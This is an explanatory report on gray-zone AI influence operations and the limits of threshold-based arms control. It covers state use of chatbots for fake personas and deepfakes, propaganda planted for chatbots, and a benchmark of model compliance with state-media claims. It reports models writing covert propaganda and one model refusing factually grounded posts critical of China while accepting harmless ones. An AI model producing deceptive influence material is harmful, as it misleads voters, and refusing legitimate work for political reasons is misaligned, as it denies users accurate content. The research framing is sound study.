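# Why threshold-based arms control fits poorly with gray-zone AI influence operations

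## What is a gray-zone influence operation, and what is a threshold in arms control?

The gray zone is the range of hostile state activity that goes beyond ordinary diplomacy but stays below the level that would justify a military response. An influence operation is a coordinated effort by a state or its proxies to change what a foreign audience believes or does, usually with its origin hidden. States commonly use these operations in the gray zone, and increasingly use AI to write, voice and illustrate the material. Arms control consists of agreements between rival states to limit their weapons. Many of these agreements depend on a threshold, a line that a state has to cross before a duty, a right to respond or a penalty applies.

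### The gray zone

Western researchers popularized the term "gray zone" in the 2010s, but the conduct it describes is old. During the Cold War, the American diplomat George Kennan used "political warfare" to mean everything a nation can do, short of war, to get its way.

The US Congress put a definition into law in 2022, now a note in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. Gray zone activity, on this definition, falls between ordinary statecraft and open warfare, and the state behind it wants to gain as much as it can without provoking a "kinetic" (that is, physically destructive) military response from the United States. Congress then sorted operations into five kinds:

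- covert operations, which the adversary means to keep undetected and does;
- detectible covert operations, which the United States discovers anyway but does not publicly pin on anyone;
- unattributable operations, which the adversary expects the United States to notice but not to blame on it in public;
- deniable operations, where the adversary expects the blame and denies it to limit the response;
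- open operations, which the adversary admits.

An operation's place on this scale depends on what the adversary wants known and what the US government chooses to announce, not on how much harm it does. A network of fake accounts can therefore change category on the day the government names its sponsor.

The same law required US intelligence agencies to agree on their vocabulary, which led to the National Intelligence Council's *Updated IC Gray Zone Lexicon* (2024). The council found existing definitions vague, especially at the bottom edge, where they relied on undefined phrases like "ordinary statecraft". Its own version sets out a range from peaceful diplomacy, trade and personal contact to armed conflict. At the top edge, the sponsor of a gray zone campaign intends to stay below the "perceived threshold" for armed conflict. The threshold is "perceived" because the sponsor is guessing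 how much the target will tolerate.

The National Intelligence Council also reports that Chinese, Iranian, North Korean and Russian leaders regard some of this conduct as routine statecraft and accuse the United States of doing it too. The parties to any negotiation would therefore start without an agreed term for what they were trying to limit.

### Open and hidden influence

Governments try to sway foreign publics all the time, and most of it is unremarkable. In public diplomacy a state addresses a foreign audience under its own name, through an ambassador's newspaper article, say, or a scholarship programme. Open propaganda is cruder and more one-sided, but the audience can still find out who is talking, as with a broadcaster that everyone knows a government owns. A covert operation conceals the sponsor, or at least lets the sponsor deny involvement plausibly. (Intelligence agencies keep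 a separate word, clandestine, for operations whose very existence is secret. An influence operation has to reach its audience to work, so what it hides is normally the sender.)

The same text can be overt or covert depending on where it appears. The European External Action Service (EEAS), the European Union's diplomatic service, describes material from state-controlled outlets, including China's broadcaster CGTN, reappearing on intermediary sites that disguise where it came from. Material that is open propaganda on CGTN becomes part of a covert operation when one of these sites republishes it almost unchanged.

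In its annual report on what the EU calls foreign information manipulation and interference, EEAS (2026) analysed 540 incidents from 2025. It attributed 29% to Russia and 6% to China and left 65% unattributed, though it saw signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks in those too. AI was used in 27% of the incidents. Among roughly 3,000 of the most active channels, only 9.5% were official or state-controlled. EEAS counts the other 90.5% as covert, but most of these are "state-aligned" channels that it has not tied to any government, and a channel can repeat Moscow's messages without taking orders from it. The sample also depends on which regions and languages EEAS monitors. Even so, covert activity looks much larger than open activity. EEAS calls the whole pattern of behaviour "mostly non-illegal".

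Some researchers use "influence operation" much more broadly. Yadav, Riedl and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes an Influence Operation Malign?*, include any organised attempt to affect an audience, including advertising and polio campaigns, and ask which attempts a democracy should accept. They propose that an acceptable operation has a clear origin, has sound content, and does not urge its audience towards violence or hatred. It must pass all three tests, so a true story from a disguised source fails.

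Their main cross-border example is American. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US military secretly paid Iraqi newspapers to run stories its troops had written, and the government hired the British firm Bell Pottinger for a $540 million covert propaganda campaign. A rule against hidden influence would have applied to the United States as well as its rivals.

### Arms control, with a case where counting worked

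*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) defines arms control broadly, as any agreement between states to control how they develop, produce, field or use weapons. Some agreements try to stop a technology from spreading, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Others ban a weapon outright, cap the number each side may hold, or restrict its use in war. Scharre and Lamberth stress that states usually compete without such agreements. Where arms control has succeeded, the parties usually had a simple line that both understood, such as "no gas", and some way of knowing whether the other side was respecting it.

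That second requirement is verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. It is awkward because the openness that would reassure a rival can also show the rival where to strike.

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, handled the difficulty well for about a decade. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each side could deploy at most 1,550 strategic nuclear warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. To check the warhead limit, the two governments exchanged lists showing how many warheads each missile carried. Inspectors then arrived at a base on short notice and picked one missile. The hosts could cover its re-entry vehicles, the casings that protect warheads as they fall through the atmosphere, to hide the design. But the number of vehicles had to be clear, and since each held one warhead,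 inspectors could check the total by counting the covered shapes.

The treaty allowed each country 18 inspections a year, and the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* reports that both used all 18 in 2011. Each missile carried a unique identifier. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, so the United States knew when to look for it by satellite.

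This method did not work for bombers, because neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons aboard them and an inspector would have found nothing to count. The negotiators agreed to count each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20. Even in this model treaty, the counting rules depended on what an inspector could see.

Both countries announced that they had met the limits by the February 2018 deadline. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead cap during parts of 2024. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. It still had no replacement late that September, as Dave DeCamp reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

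A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline, a notification or an exchange of information, lowers the risk that states misread each other but does not limit any weapon. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow warn each other of ballistic missile launches so that neither mistakes a test for an attack. The U.S. State Department (2023) said it was still sending those warnings after New START inspections had stopped.

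### The legal ladder

International law classifies hostile acts between states by gravity, and a victim state has more options for responding to graver acts. The table outlines the categories, though states disagree about where to draw nearly every line between them.

| Step | What puts an act there | What the victim may do |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful influence | It breaks no rule of international law, however unwelcome it is | Protest, or reply with unfriendly but lawful acts |
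| Violation of sovereignty | It intrudes on another state's territory or government functions | Countermeasures, if sovereignty is a rule; otherwise as above |
| Prohibited intervention | It coerces a state in matters that state is entitled to decide for itself | Countermeasures |
| Use of force | It involves armed force, or has comparable scale and effects | Countermeasures without force; appeal to the UN Security Council |
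| Armed attack | It is a use of force of the gravest kind | Self-defence, including military force, alone or with allies |

Retorsion is an unfriendly but lawful response to another state's conduct. The Czech Republic's *Position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace* lists visa restrictions and recalling an ambassador as examples. States can use these measures at every step because they don't have to prove a breach of law first.

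Countermeasures are stronger because they are acts that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a treaty obligation. The victim may take them only against a state that has itself broken international law. Canada's statement of the limits, reproduced by CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, is typical. It says countermeasures must aim to make the wrongdoer comply with international law, be proportionate, and not involve force or the threat of it. They also require attribution, which means establishing who carried out the operation and whether a state is responsible.

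Article 51 of the UN Charter permits self-defence only in response to an armed attack. The International Court of Justice held in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, which CCDCOE's *Scenario 03* cites, that an armed attack needs sufficient "scale and effects". The use of force, a lesser category, comes from Article 2(4).

*Respect for Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, describes a disagreement over whether sovereignty is a rule that a state can break. The Tallinn Manuals, in which a group of experts restated how international law applies to cyber operations, treat it as one. A later view within the US Defense Department treats sovereignty as a background principle that supports other rules, such as the ban on coercive intervention, but cannot be broken on its own.

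CCDCOE's *Scenario 17* shows why it matters whether sovereignty is a binding rule. Hackers from one state's armed forces infect computers in another state with ransomware, which keeps them encrypted until the owner pays. Hospitals postpone operations, trains run late and courts cannot accept filings. *Scenario 17* concludes that this is probably not a use of force, since the damage is not physical or severe enough. It also finds no prohibited intervention, because the attackers were not trying to force a government decision. It does find a violation of sovereignty, since public systems stopped working and the attack interfered with the courts. A government that rejects sovereignty as a rule would find none of these three breaches, and the victim could respond only with protest and retorsion (unfriendly but lawful measures). Influence operations are even harder to classify because they typically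 don't disable any systems.

### Three kinds of rule

An attack trigger is a threshold defined by an armed attack or a use of force. The clearest example is Article 51 of the UN Charter, under which the right of self-defense arises only once there is an armed attack.

A capability threshold is a limit on something countable or measurable, such as 1,550 warheads or, in newer proposals, the computing power used to train an AI model. It can bind states in peacetime, before any weapon is used. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty set its threshold by range. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles that could fly between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and destroyed 2,692 of them. Thresholds also encourage states to design around them. As the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* recounts, the United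 States accused Russia of testing the same missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some missiles, and below 500 kilometres from a mobile one. By this account, Russia used two legal tests to develop a banned weapon. Russia denied that the missile could fly that far, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

A conduct rule forbids or requires an act regardless of the harm that results. The same treaty contained such a rule, which barred each side from interfering with the other's photo-reconnaissance satellites. A party that blinded a satellite would have breached the treaty at once, even if the satellite had been about to photograph an empty field.

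### The claim and the reply to it

This report examines the claim that agreements based on thresholds, especially attack triggers, fit gray-zone AI influence operations poorly. The sponsor of such an operation plans it to stay below the point where a response becomes lawful or likely. The operation uses accounts, texts and software that have ordinary civilian uses and can't be counted the way weapons on a base can. If the claim is right, a state could comply fully with every such agreement and continue its influence operations.

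The best defense of these thresholds is that they exist to keep rivals from war and ruinous arms races, not to stop influence operations. They have had some success at their intended purpose. NTI, a group that works on nuclear risk, credits a series of treaties with helping to cut the world's nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* adds that arms control at its best gives rivals predictability.

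On this view, the gray zone is even a sign of success. Dave Pitts, writing for The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, observes that great powers turn to gray-zone methods largely because they fear the consequences of open war. Pitts concludes instead that unanswered attacks invite more of them. A defender of thresholds can accept his observation and argue that propaganda is worth tolerating if the alternative is missiles.

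Both sides accept that influence operations fall below the threshold. They disagree about whether that is a defect in the agreements and whether states could add rules for activity below it without weakening the threshold's restraint on war.

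## How do states use AI in influence operations, and how well does it work?

States now use AI at every stage of an influence operation, mostly to do familiar work faster and with fewer people. The benefit to these operations is far less certain. In experiments, AI has shifted the opinions of people who agreed to talk to it, but no public evidence shows that a foreign campaign using AI has changed the result of an election.

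### From choosing an audience to counting views

An operator starts by choosing whom to address, which used to take analysts who spoke the language and had time to follow local arguments. GoLaxy, a Chinese firm with roots in the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, planned to automate this work. Researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained nearly 400 pages of the firm's internal documents, which the *New York Times* reported on in August 2025. The documents describe a system that gathers social media posts, profiles individual users and has a language model write messages to suit each profile. The firm held data on 117 members of the US Congress and on more than 2,000 American political figures and commentators. The documents also describe work around Hong Kong's 2020 security law and Taiwan's 2024 election. GoLaxy denied building bot networks or doing any work on elections. The documents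 are evidence that it prepared the American profiles, but nobody has shown that it used them in a campaign.

The savings from AI are easiest to see in writing. DCWeekly, a fake American news site that served a Russian operation, began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles in September 2023. In *Generative Propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared the site's output before and after the change. The number of articles more than doubled and the range of topics widened, while survey respondents found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. Language models also translate, so an office in Moscow or Tehran needs fewer native speakers of the languages it targets.

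The material also needs an apparent author. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 stories under their names. About a dozen online outlets published the articles, according to *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026). *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, on how authentic the articles seemed to the editors who ran them.

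AI lets states make images and video without actors or editing suites. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, a Russian network called Matryoshka, also known as Operation Overload, posted AI-made clips in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher seemed to urge Americans not to vote for Democrats. Other clips imitated CNN and BBC reports. The quality varies widely, and simple editing is often good enough.

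Placing the material is harder to automate, because an operation's message spreads further when someone trusted passes it on. A Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 used ChatGPT to help set up a fake think tank, which hired unwitting employees and worked to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Drozdiak reports that in September Anthropic disabled accounts that had used its Claude model to produce material for Russian state media, including false claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu.

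AI can also run fake accounts. *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a commercial service that managed more than 100 fake personas on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Claude decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post, based on the persona's politics. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their posts went viral. Anthropic thought the pattern resembled state-backed work but did not confirm who the clients were.

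The last step is measuring the response, and operators may be misleading their own employers about it. OpenAI's June 2025 threat report describes a Chinese operation whose staff used ChatGPT to write social media comments and draft an internal performance review of the campaign. The numbers in such reviews are easy to fake. Matryoshka's clips on X gained up to 200,000 views in their first hour and then stopped gaining any, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026). Almost nobody liked or reposted them.

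### The fake video of James Talarico

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting opened in Texas, an account on X posted two videos of a man speaking to the camera. He used the name of a real person who had attended a San Antonio middle school, and he falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of sexually assaulting him there in 2012. Talarico had taught English at the school, so the story included a true detail.

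The real former pupil told Lead Stories fact-checkers by telephone the next day that he was not the man in the videos, that Talarico had never abused him, and that somebody had probably taken pictures from his Facebook page (*FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee*, 2026). An online detection tool rated the two videos 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated. Such tools make mistakes, but the fact-checkers also noticed that the lips did not match the sound and the body was oddly still. Hany Farid, a Dartmouth professor who studies deepfakes, separately judged that AI had probably generated the video.

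The account behind the video may have been set up weeks in advance. *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, reports that somebody created the account in September with the stolen name and photograph, that fifteen bots shared the video at once, and that a right-wing account with 185,000 followers then picked it up. Other outlets support the claim that the video spread widely. It drew more than 850,000 views in its first day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, though one person can account for several views and some may have been automated. One post had passed 1.3 million views by the time NBC News reported on it. X suspended the account, but copies of the video were still online a week after it appeared.

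Graphika, a company that tracks influence operations, concluded within a day and with high confidence that the video came from Storm-1516, a Russian operation. Linvill found that accounts sharing it had also shared earlier Storm-1516 material, according to the Associated Press report *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (MPR News, 2026). In 2024, the operation made a very similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president. Researchers link Storm-1516 to Russian military intelligence. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) mentions a public attribution of that kind in its account of another campaign, which aimed to undermine international trust in the Baltic countries' ability to defend themselves. The Russian embassy in Washington did not respond to questions about the Texas video, but it has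 previously denied interfering in American elections.

The morning after the video appeared on social media, NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview (the summary above its search results) and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the matter. In September, Google and Microsoft had announced safeguards for the midterms. Neither company answered NewsGuard's questions.

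Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article and once ran the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, attributes the failure to a data void. When a claim is hours old, there is no reliable reporting on it yet, so nearly everything a search can find comes from whoever made it up. The tools most likely found the claim by searching the web as they answered, since they could hardly have learned a day-old claim in training. Brandt thinks it is unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting the chatbots, and it may just have been lucky.

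Talarico won, becoming the first Democrat Texas has elected to the Senate since 1988 (Cobler, 2026, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*). His win makes it hard to argue that the operation achieved its presumed goal in that race, though the video may still have lost him votes.

Shalev (2026), in *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we’ll fund out if it worked*, found no statement naming Russia from the director of national intelligence, the FBI or the cybersecurity agency CISA as of the eve of the election. If that search was complete, the video was still a "detectible covert" operation on the scale that Congress wrote into law in 2022, because the US government had not publicly blamed anyone, even though newspapers had identified the suspects.

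Tuquero (2026), in *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims*, described AI-made attack ads about Talarico that a conservative American nonprofit had released months before foreign operatives used AI against him. A rule against deceptive AI video would cover both the ads and the Russian fake, but an agreement between states about foreign interference would cover only the fake, and only once someone had shown where it came from.

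### Material planted for chatbots

Other Russian efforts seem to be aimed at chatbots. The Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of about 150 websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Some researchers suspect that its operators want AI companies to collect the articles as training data, or chatbots to find them when they search.

Researchers disagree about how well deliberate efforts to feed propaganda to chatbots work. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, put questions about Kremlin falsehoods to four popular chatbots. About 5% of the answers repeated a falsehood, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often to warn about them. They concluded that gaps in reliable coverage explained the bad answers better than deliberate poisoning did. Drozdiak reports on a July 2026 study, published by the think tank Demos, in which the British research company CASM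 Technology found that Russian actors had deliberately targeted chatbots. The chatbots cited a propaganda group as a legitimate source in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries, or about one in six. The two teams asked different questions of different systems a year apart, so the figures don't establish a trend. Rates are probably higher for obscure questions, on which there is little independent reporting.

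Many large news organisations also block AI companies from collecting their articles, for copyright reasons. Propaganda sites have no reason to do that, so state media can make up a larger share of what a chatbot finds.

### What US intelligence reported before the midterms

American intelligence agencies concluded in classified assessments during 2026 that the Kremlin had authorised a new online campaign to deepen divisions among Americans, according to *New York Times* reporting summarised in NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026). Officials told the newspaper that the campaign looked less extensive and less coordinated than some earlier ones. They had found no sign that Russia was trying to break into voting equipment.

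In October Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees, told Politico that another classified report covered Russia's use of AI tools to spread disinformation and weaken trust in candidates and the elections. Himes told NPR that the aim was to create "a sense of chaos and anarchy" (*Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms*, 2026).

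The three main adversaries had different goals. People familiar with the intelligence told Drozdiak that Russia attacked lawmakers who had supported Ukraine, China-backed efforts concentrated on races that mattered for US policy towards China, and Iran tried to weaken faith in the electoral system as a whole. Russia was the most aggressive. A Chinese embassy spokesperson said that China opposes disinformation. These accounts deserve some caution because they come from anonymous officials and opposition politicians describing documents the public cannot read, though the technical findings from Graphika and Clemson are consistent with them.

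Meanwhile the Trump administration had closed the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the Foreign Malign Influence Center, arguing that they curtailed free speech. That left fewer officials responsible for telling the public about videos like the one in Texas.

### An American campaign

The United States has run similar operations. *Pentagon Ran Secret Anti-Vax Campaign to Undermine China During Pandemic*, a June 2024 Reuters investigation by Chris Bing and Joel Schectman, found that from the spring of 2020 the US military used fake social media accounts posing as Filipinos to discredit Chinese medical aid. The accounts targeted face masks, test kits and later the Sinovac vaccine, the first available in the Philippines. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X that matched former officials' descriptions. Most dated from the summer of 2020, and many used a Tagalog slogan meaning "China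 is the virus".

The campaign later spread to Central Asia and the Middle East, where the accounts told Muslims that the Chinese vaccine contained pork gelatin and was therefore forbidden. American diplomats in the region objected, but military commanders could overrule them because a 2019 Pentagon order had put competition with China and Russia on the same level as active combat. The Biden administration stopped the campaign in 2021. A senior defense official acknowledged to Reuters that the military had disparaged the Chinese vaccine. X removed the accounts after Reuters asked about them.

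Reuters could not say how many Filipinos refused a vaccine because of the posts. The country's vaccination rate was very low in mid-2021, but Filipinos had distrusted vaccines since a dengue vaccination programme went wrong several years earlier. Contractors and soldiers ran this deniable campaign, which could plausibly have led to deaths, without a language model. The labour went into inventing hundreds of Filipino personas and writing their posts, which ChatGPT can now do in minutes.

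### Will the models help?

AI companies train their models to refuse some of this work, and Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) tested how often they do in *InfoOps Bench*. Each week their system collects about a million items from outlets and accounts tied to Russia, China and Iran, picks out claims that would do serious harm if widely believed, and samples 50 of them. The team then asks 17 models to promote each claim, using four prompts. The simplest is a request for a social media post, and the most elaborate has the model play a news influencer or a campaigner. None mentions propaganda or the claim's source.

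A separate model grades the answers. An answer counts as compliance if it keeps the claim intact or makes it more harmful, for instance by adding invented details. The grader agreed with human judges 92.3% of the time. The team also asked for posts about harmless facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, to find out whether a low score reflected good judgement or a general refusal to write about politics. The table gives the results for five of the models in July 2026.

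| Model | Complied with state-media claims | Made the claim worse | Complied with harmless claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 9% | 1.1% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44% | 0.0% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62% | 17.3% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 63% | 1.5% | 98% |
| Ministral 3B (Mistral) | 88% | 66.5% | 95% |

Models complied most often with the plain request, so an operator hardly needs clever prompting. A model's size was a poor predictor of its safety, and newer models were not always stricter. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied with 13.2% of requests, compared with about 3% for its predecessor. Haiku scored well partly because it was cautious about all political posts, including harmless ones.

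Quelle and colleagues also found models that refused for reasons unrelated to harm. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote posts for 96% of the harmless claims but for only 18% of factually grounded claims critical of China, such as those about the violent suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests. A government could evidently build a model that refuses to write posts that embarrass it but still writes posts that embarrass other governments.

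The team ran the benchmark only in English, which they think understates the problem in other languages. Some of the claims are opinions or predictions that can't be proven false, and a person may have honest reasons to post them. The most important limit is that the team measured willingness to comply and did not test whether anyone would believe the output.

### Does any of it persuade people?

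Researchers have tested AI persuasion directly, with samples large enough to give fairly precise answers. The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 language models that tried to change their views on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short written message, depending on the model. At least a third of the effect remained a month later.

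The researchers then looked for what made a model persuasive. Additional training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%, and instructing the model to pack its answers with facts and evidence raised it by 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. That result should reduce some of the concern about GoLaxy's profiles, though GoLaxy may have wanted them for choosing targets, which the experiment did not test. The most persuasive configuration shifted people's views by almost 16 points on average. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, which would not trouble the operator of a covert campaign.

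Two more findings matter for arms control. With persuasion training, a small model that anyone can download was as persuasive as GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models. In an earlier experiment with about 26,000 Americans, Hackenburg and colleagues compared messages from 24 models and found that the largest were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size (*Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion*, 2025).

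Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues*, had chatbots argue for a candidate before national elections in three countries. Among 2,306 Americans, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect researchers had measured for campaign advertisements in earlier elections. A chatbot arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the shifts among opposing voters were around ten points. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates that had a winner. Without those facts, it did no better than people. This benefit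 from personal information fits poorly with the British result on tailoring, which deserves more weight because its sample was much larger.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut et al., 2026) found that a model told to manipulate people could change their behaviour as well as their beliefs on public policy, finance and health.

Sceptics have good replies to all this. A 3.9-point move on a 100-point scale doesn't mean that 3.9% of voters switched, because most people can warm slightly to a candidate and still vote against them. The experiments also paid participants to hold a conversation, typically for several minutes and with no rival campaign responding, whereas someone scrolling past a deepfake sees it for a few seconds. Almost none of the 2025 and 2026 operations described above tried to hold long conversations with voters, so the strongest experimental results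 concern a method that states have rarely been caught using.

Exposed campaigns have also tended to reach few people, or people already inclined to agree. When OpenAI described five covert operations in May 2024, it placed none above the second step of a six-step scale of impact. Eady and colleagues (2023) found that 1% of the Twitter users in their sample accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian troll accounts in 2016, and that most of these users were already strongly Republican. They found no measurable link between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes or voting. *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) cites sources familiar with a classified assessment, which found no evidence that any foreign power successfully interfered in the presidential election, although Russia, Iran and China had all run campaigns. The 2026 midterms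 look similar so far. Experts quoted in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) suggested that the real harm may lie in deeper divisions and lost trust.

That last suggestion is plausible but very hard to test, because trust in elections falls for many domestic reasons and researchers can't observe what would have happened in the United States without Russian bots. The sceptics are probably right about single elections, but their evidence mostly predates cheap AI-generated video and chatbots that answer questions about the news. It is also of little help in judging the effects of several years of steady exposure.

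### The features that matter for an agreement

AI influence operations can cost far less than weapons programmes. A missile programme needs factories and test ranges, which satellites can see, whereas the Talarico operation needed some stolen photographs, a video generator and a few social media accounts. A government could replace these within days, so destroying stockpiles, which worked for intermediate-range missiles, would achieve little.

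A capability threshold based on the computing power used in training, and set high enough to single out the most advanced systems, would miss small models that can assist influence operations. Ministral 3B, for example, complied with 88% of the requests in InfoOps Bench and can run on an ordinary laptop. The companies that publish threat reports also can't see the prompts of an operator who downloads such a model and runs it privately. The published cases therefore lean towards less careful operators who use an American company's chatbot.

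Private companies own nearly everything else in the chain. X hosted the Texas video and suspended the account. Google and Microsoft ran the tools that repeated the claim. A treaty binds governments, but no government controlled the places where this operation could have been stopped.

The operation also did no physical damage and had no single moment of attack. If the account of its origins is right, somebody opened the X profile in September. The video appeared on 20 October, the chatbots repeated it on the 21st, and copies were circulating on the 27th. An inspector could defend any of these as the date of the attack. The operation might have changed no votes, and neither Russia nor the United States could prove otherwise, which is a serious problem for any agreement that bases a response on the amount of harm done.

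## Which military doctrines blur the line between peace and conflict?

Russia, China, the United States and NATO have all published texts that describe a blurred line between peace and conflict, but the texts take different positions on it. Some hold that no real line exists. Some accept the line and call for armed forces to be very active on the peaceful side of it. Others mainly criticize rivals for ignoring it. One country can hold several of these positions, and all four actors still treat an armed attack as a distinct event with its own consequences.

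### Russia and information confrontation

Russian military writers use "information confrontation" for a struggle over information that continues whether or not there is armed fighting. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026), a study for the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats, calls it "continued conflict in the information domain". Its tools range from psychological operations and intelligence work to electronic warfare. Citing a 2015 article by two Russian officers, Sergey Chekinov and Sergey Bogdanov, the study reports that Russia considers superiority in this field essential to victory, both in open conflict and in "notional peacetime". The word "notional" implies that, at least for information, they no longer believe in a line between peace and conflict.

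Russia's *Conceptual Views Regarding the Activities of the Armed Forces*, which the Defence Ministry issued in 2011, defines information war as a confrontation between states in the information space. The definition covers damaging computer systems, undermining another country's political system, "massive brainwashing of the population" to destabilise the country, and forcing its government into decisions that suit the attacker. It requires no troop movements or declaration of war. The document defines an information weapon as any technology, means or method that a state uses to wage information war, so the fake Talarico videos would qualify if a Russian agency made them. China and four Central Asian states had already accepted the same definition of information war in a 2009 agreement with Russia under the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation.

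The ministry then restored a line between peace and conflict in its account of information war. It told the armed forces to respect other states' sovereignty, stay out of their internal affairs and not use force. It also listed steps for handling a conflict in the information space, starting with negotiation and the UN Security Council. In the English translation, at least, Russia may use its right of self-defence once the conflict escalates into a "crisis phase", and the glossary defines a crisis as the stage at which a party turns to military force.

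Vladimir Putin signed the current Information Security Doctrine on 5 December 2016. In it the Russian Federation (2016) describes itself almost entirely as a victim. It says that foreign intelligence services use "information and psychological tools" to destabilise countries, that foreign media publish biased material about Russia, and that outside pressure on young Russians erodes traditional values. *Russia's new Information Security Doctrine* (2017), a Finnish commentary, judged the text sharper than the 2000 version it replaced and "almost bellicose in tone". The clearest sign of a more active role is an instruction to upgrade the armed forces' "forces and means of information confrontation". But the doctrine still distinguishes peace from war, listing peacetime, a direct threat of aggression, and wartime as separate conditions in which Russia's networks must keep working.

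Russia's 2021 National Security Strategy went further, claiming the right to respond with symmetrical or asymmetrical measures to "unfriendly" acts that threaten the country's sovereignty, including sanctions and hostile uses of information technology. An act can be unfriendly without being illegal or amounting to an armed attack.

Russia may adopt a harsher information doctrine. *The kremlin Is Preparing a New Doctrine of Digital Control*, published by the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine in February 2026, reported that Russian authorities had announced a new version that would treat Western digital technology as a systemic threat. The service is not a neutral observer, but it was describing a public announcement. Kamusella's *The Doctrine of Information Security of the Russian Federation* (2026), a survey current to 21 August, still treated the 2016 text as the formal doctrine.

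According to an analysis in Small Wars Journal, contributors to *Military Thought*, the Defence Ministry's main journal, have treated the formation of values and collective identity as a security battlefield since at least 2014. On this reading, Moscow's "traditional values" campaign at home and its information operations abroad belong to a single policy of protecting Russian identity while eroding the shared identity of rival societies. This would explain why the official texts discuss Russian youth at such length. However, it remains an inference from journal articles, and governments don't act on many of the articles officers write.

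### The doctrine Gerasimov never wrote

In February 2013 the *Military-Industrial Courier*, a small Russian trade paper, published an article by General Valery Gerasimov, the new chief of the General Staff. HuffPost later published the key passages in a translation by the journalist Robert Coalson. Gerasimov saw "a tendency toward blurring the lines between the states of war and peace". He wrote that wars are no longer declared and that non-military means have often proved more effective than weapons. In his account, states combine political, economic, informational and humanitarian pressure with the "protest potential" of the target's population, and use troops openly only "at a certain stage", mostly to secure the final success.

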